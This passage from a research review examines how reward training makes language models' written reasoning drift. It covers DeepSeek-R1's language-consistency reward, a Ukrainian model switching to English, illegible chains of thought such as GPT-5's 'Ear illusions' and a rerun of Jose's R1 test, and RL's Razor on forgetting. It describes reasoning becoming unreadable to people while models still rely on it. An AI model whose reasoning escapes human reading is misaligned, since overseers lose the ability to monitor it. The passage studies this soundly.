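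The sample texts show mild drift at most. After reward training, Llama worked out "2 fewer" than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the usual order of the numbers but reaches the right answer. It also called a $100 dog-grooming bill "the total cost of the dog", though a person can follow both examples. Supervised training produced strange arithmetic too, including "10 - 15 = 5" from Gemma.

The models relied on the reasoning they wrote. When the team replaced a model's reasoning with text of similar length that it had written for another question, the probability of its original answer fell in every run. This matters because text that a model ignores could drift without affecting its answers.

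#### Why separate runs understood each other less

Supervised runs of the same model all imitate the same human solutions, which pulls them towards one way of writing. Each reward run instead learns from its own samples. If an unusual phrase happens to precede several correct answers early in one run, training makes that phrase more common, while another run settles on a different phrase. As in the relabelling argument, many wordings receive the same reward, so nothing pushes separate runs towards the same one.

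Qwen's runs became more legible to one another under reward training, as would be expected if they mostly kept habits from their common starting model. For Llama and Gemma, part of the gap may come from weaker reading, because the reward-trained readers were also worse at arithmetic. Weaker reading is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since differences of −0.15 and −0.14 remained after matching the models for accuracy. A more direct test would compare how well each run completes its own unfinished reasoning with how well another run completes it.

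### Rewarding one language

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, met a more visible kind of drift. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = number of words in the target language / total number of words.

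If 150 of 200 words are in the target language, the model receives a reward of 0.75. The developers added this reward directly to the others. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, switching half the words to another language increases the expected total reward only when it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Sullivan and Koller cite the lower coding performance as consistent with Theorem 3, but a slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence that the trade-off is necessary. They also doubt whether mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it.

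R1's training included other anchors. Before reward training, the developers trained the model to imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and they used supervised training again between two reward stages. They also penalized KL divergence from a reference model, but the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and they replaced the reference model every 400 steps in the first reward stage, so small changes could add up.

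The loss of accuracy can be much larger when a model reasons poorly in the required language. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K in Ukrainian raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the model switched almost entirely to English, and the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. A language-consistency reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, with a modest loss of accuracy.

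Sampling less randomly also kept about 80% of the model's words in Ukrainian. Accuracy was 63.5% to 65.6%, so more than half the gain remained. But on harder mathematics problems, the model scored 35.8% to 37.4%, barely above its 35.6% before training and well below the 47.6% it reached by switching to English. Less random sampling also restricts the search for solutions, so staying in Ukrainian may not account for the whole loss.

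*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with small models in which a language-consistency term restored consistency without lowering accuracy. The effect on accuracy evidently depends on the model, the language and the difficulty of the task.

This reward counts words without checking what they mean, so it does not protect against semantic drift. A model could satisfy it with target-language words in no sensible order.

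### Reasoning that people cannot read

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found much stranger text in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, including the line "Ear illusions." Sullivan and Koller cite this passage and a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. They report that Jose found nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing them considerably reduced performance. If so, the models were using text that people couldn't understand, much as a joint listener uses a drifted message.

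Part of that evidence has since weakened. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 through a different hosting company. In the test, R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was.

| Measure | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
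| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The same published R1 model wrote far more readable text on the second host and also solved more problems. On the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. The original host had probably set the model up badly, so most of the gibberish attributed to R1 is poor evidence of what reward training does to language.

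Jose accepted in the comments that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but thought it still showed that models make some use of illegible reasoning. Illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning but worse than clear reasoning. The rerun is evidence only about the comparison with clear reasoning, as nostalgebraist agreed. A faulty outside host is also a less likely explanation for the GPT-5 passage, since OpenAI runs that model itself.

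### Why reward training often stays close to its start

Theorem 1 describes how much drift reward training permits, but actual training may cause far less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reward training changes a model less than supervised training does. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and ran dozens of versions of each method. The reward depended only on success, with no KL penalty. When the models had learned the new tasks about equally well, the reward-trained ones kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the supervised ones lost a substantial part of theirs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same difference across several models and tasks.

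Reward training can only reinforce what the model already writes. Suppose a model answers a question with a correct, plainly worded solution 40% of the time, a correct but oddly worded one 10% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. If training just removes the wrong answers, the model gives the plain solution 80% of the time and the odd one 20%. The ratio stays four to one because both wordings earn the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training on right-or-wrong rewards leads to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, KL(trained‖start), among all fully successful models.

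In this example that divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. But KL(start‖trained) is infinite, because the trained model never writes the wrong solutions. If the starting model matches people, the model that *RL's Razor* identifies as the closest has infinite drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition. The two theorems don't contradict each other. The example shows again that drift can be infinite without any change in wording.

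The idealised result also fits the difference between Qwen and the other two models. The smallest possible KL(trained‖start) is −ln of the starting success rate, which is 0.51 nats for a question that a model already solves 60% of the time and 3.9 nats for one that it solves 2% of the time. Harder tasks therefore require more movement, though the formula does not determine how much of that movement affects what words mean.

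Shenfeld and colleagues measured performance on other tasks rather than legibility, and they caution that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Supervised training also does not necessarily do worse than reward training. In a small image-labelling task, they chose the correct labels that required the least change from the starting model, and supervised training on these labels preserved old skills even better than reward training did. The examples a model is trained on can therefore matter more than whether the training is supervised.

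*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how training on correct examples can lead to wrong answers. It analyses a simple classifier that can express the same answer in several styles, such as "4" or "four". Supervised training teaches the classifier the teacher's preferred style, and under certain conditions this preference makes it choose the wrong answer. Reward training that starts without a style preference never acquires one, because every correct style receives the same reward. The proof assumes that the average update is calculated exactly, but real training estimates it from samples, so one phrasing can gain an advantage by chance.

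Training a model on its own outputs can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected successful solutions from reward training runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. In one coding test, Llama finished 12.4 percentage points below its earlier best on the average problem after training in the original order, compared with 4.3 points after shuffled training. Mixing past successes into reward training reduced forgetting. This resembles supervised self-play, except that the examples come from the model itself.
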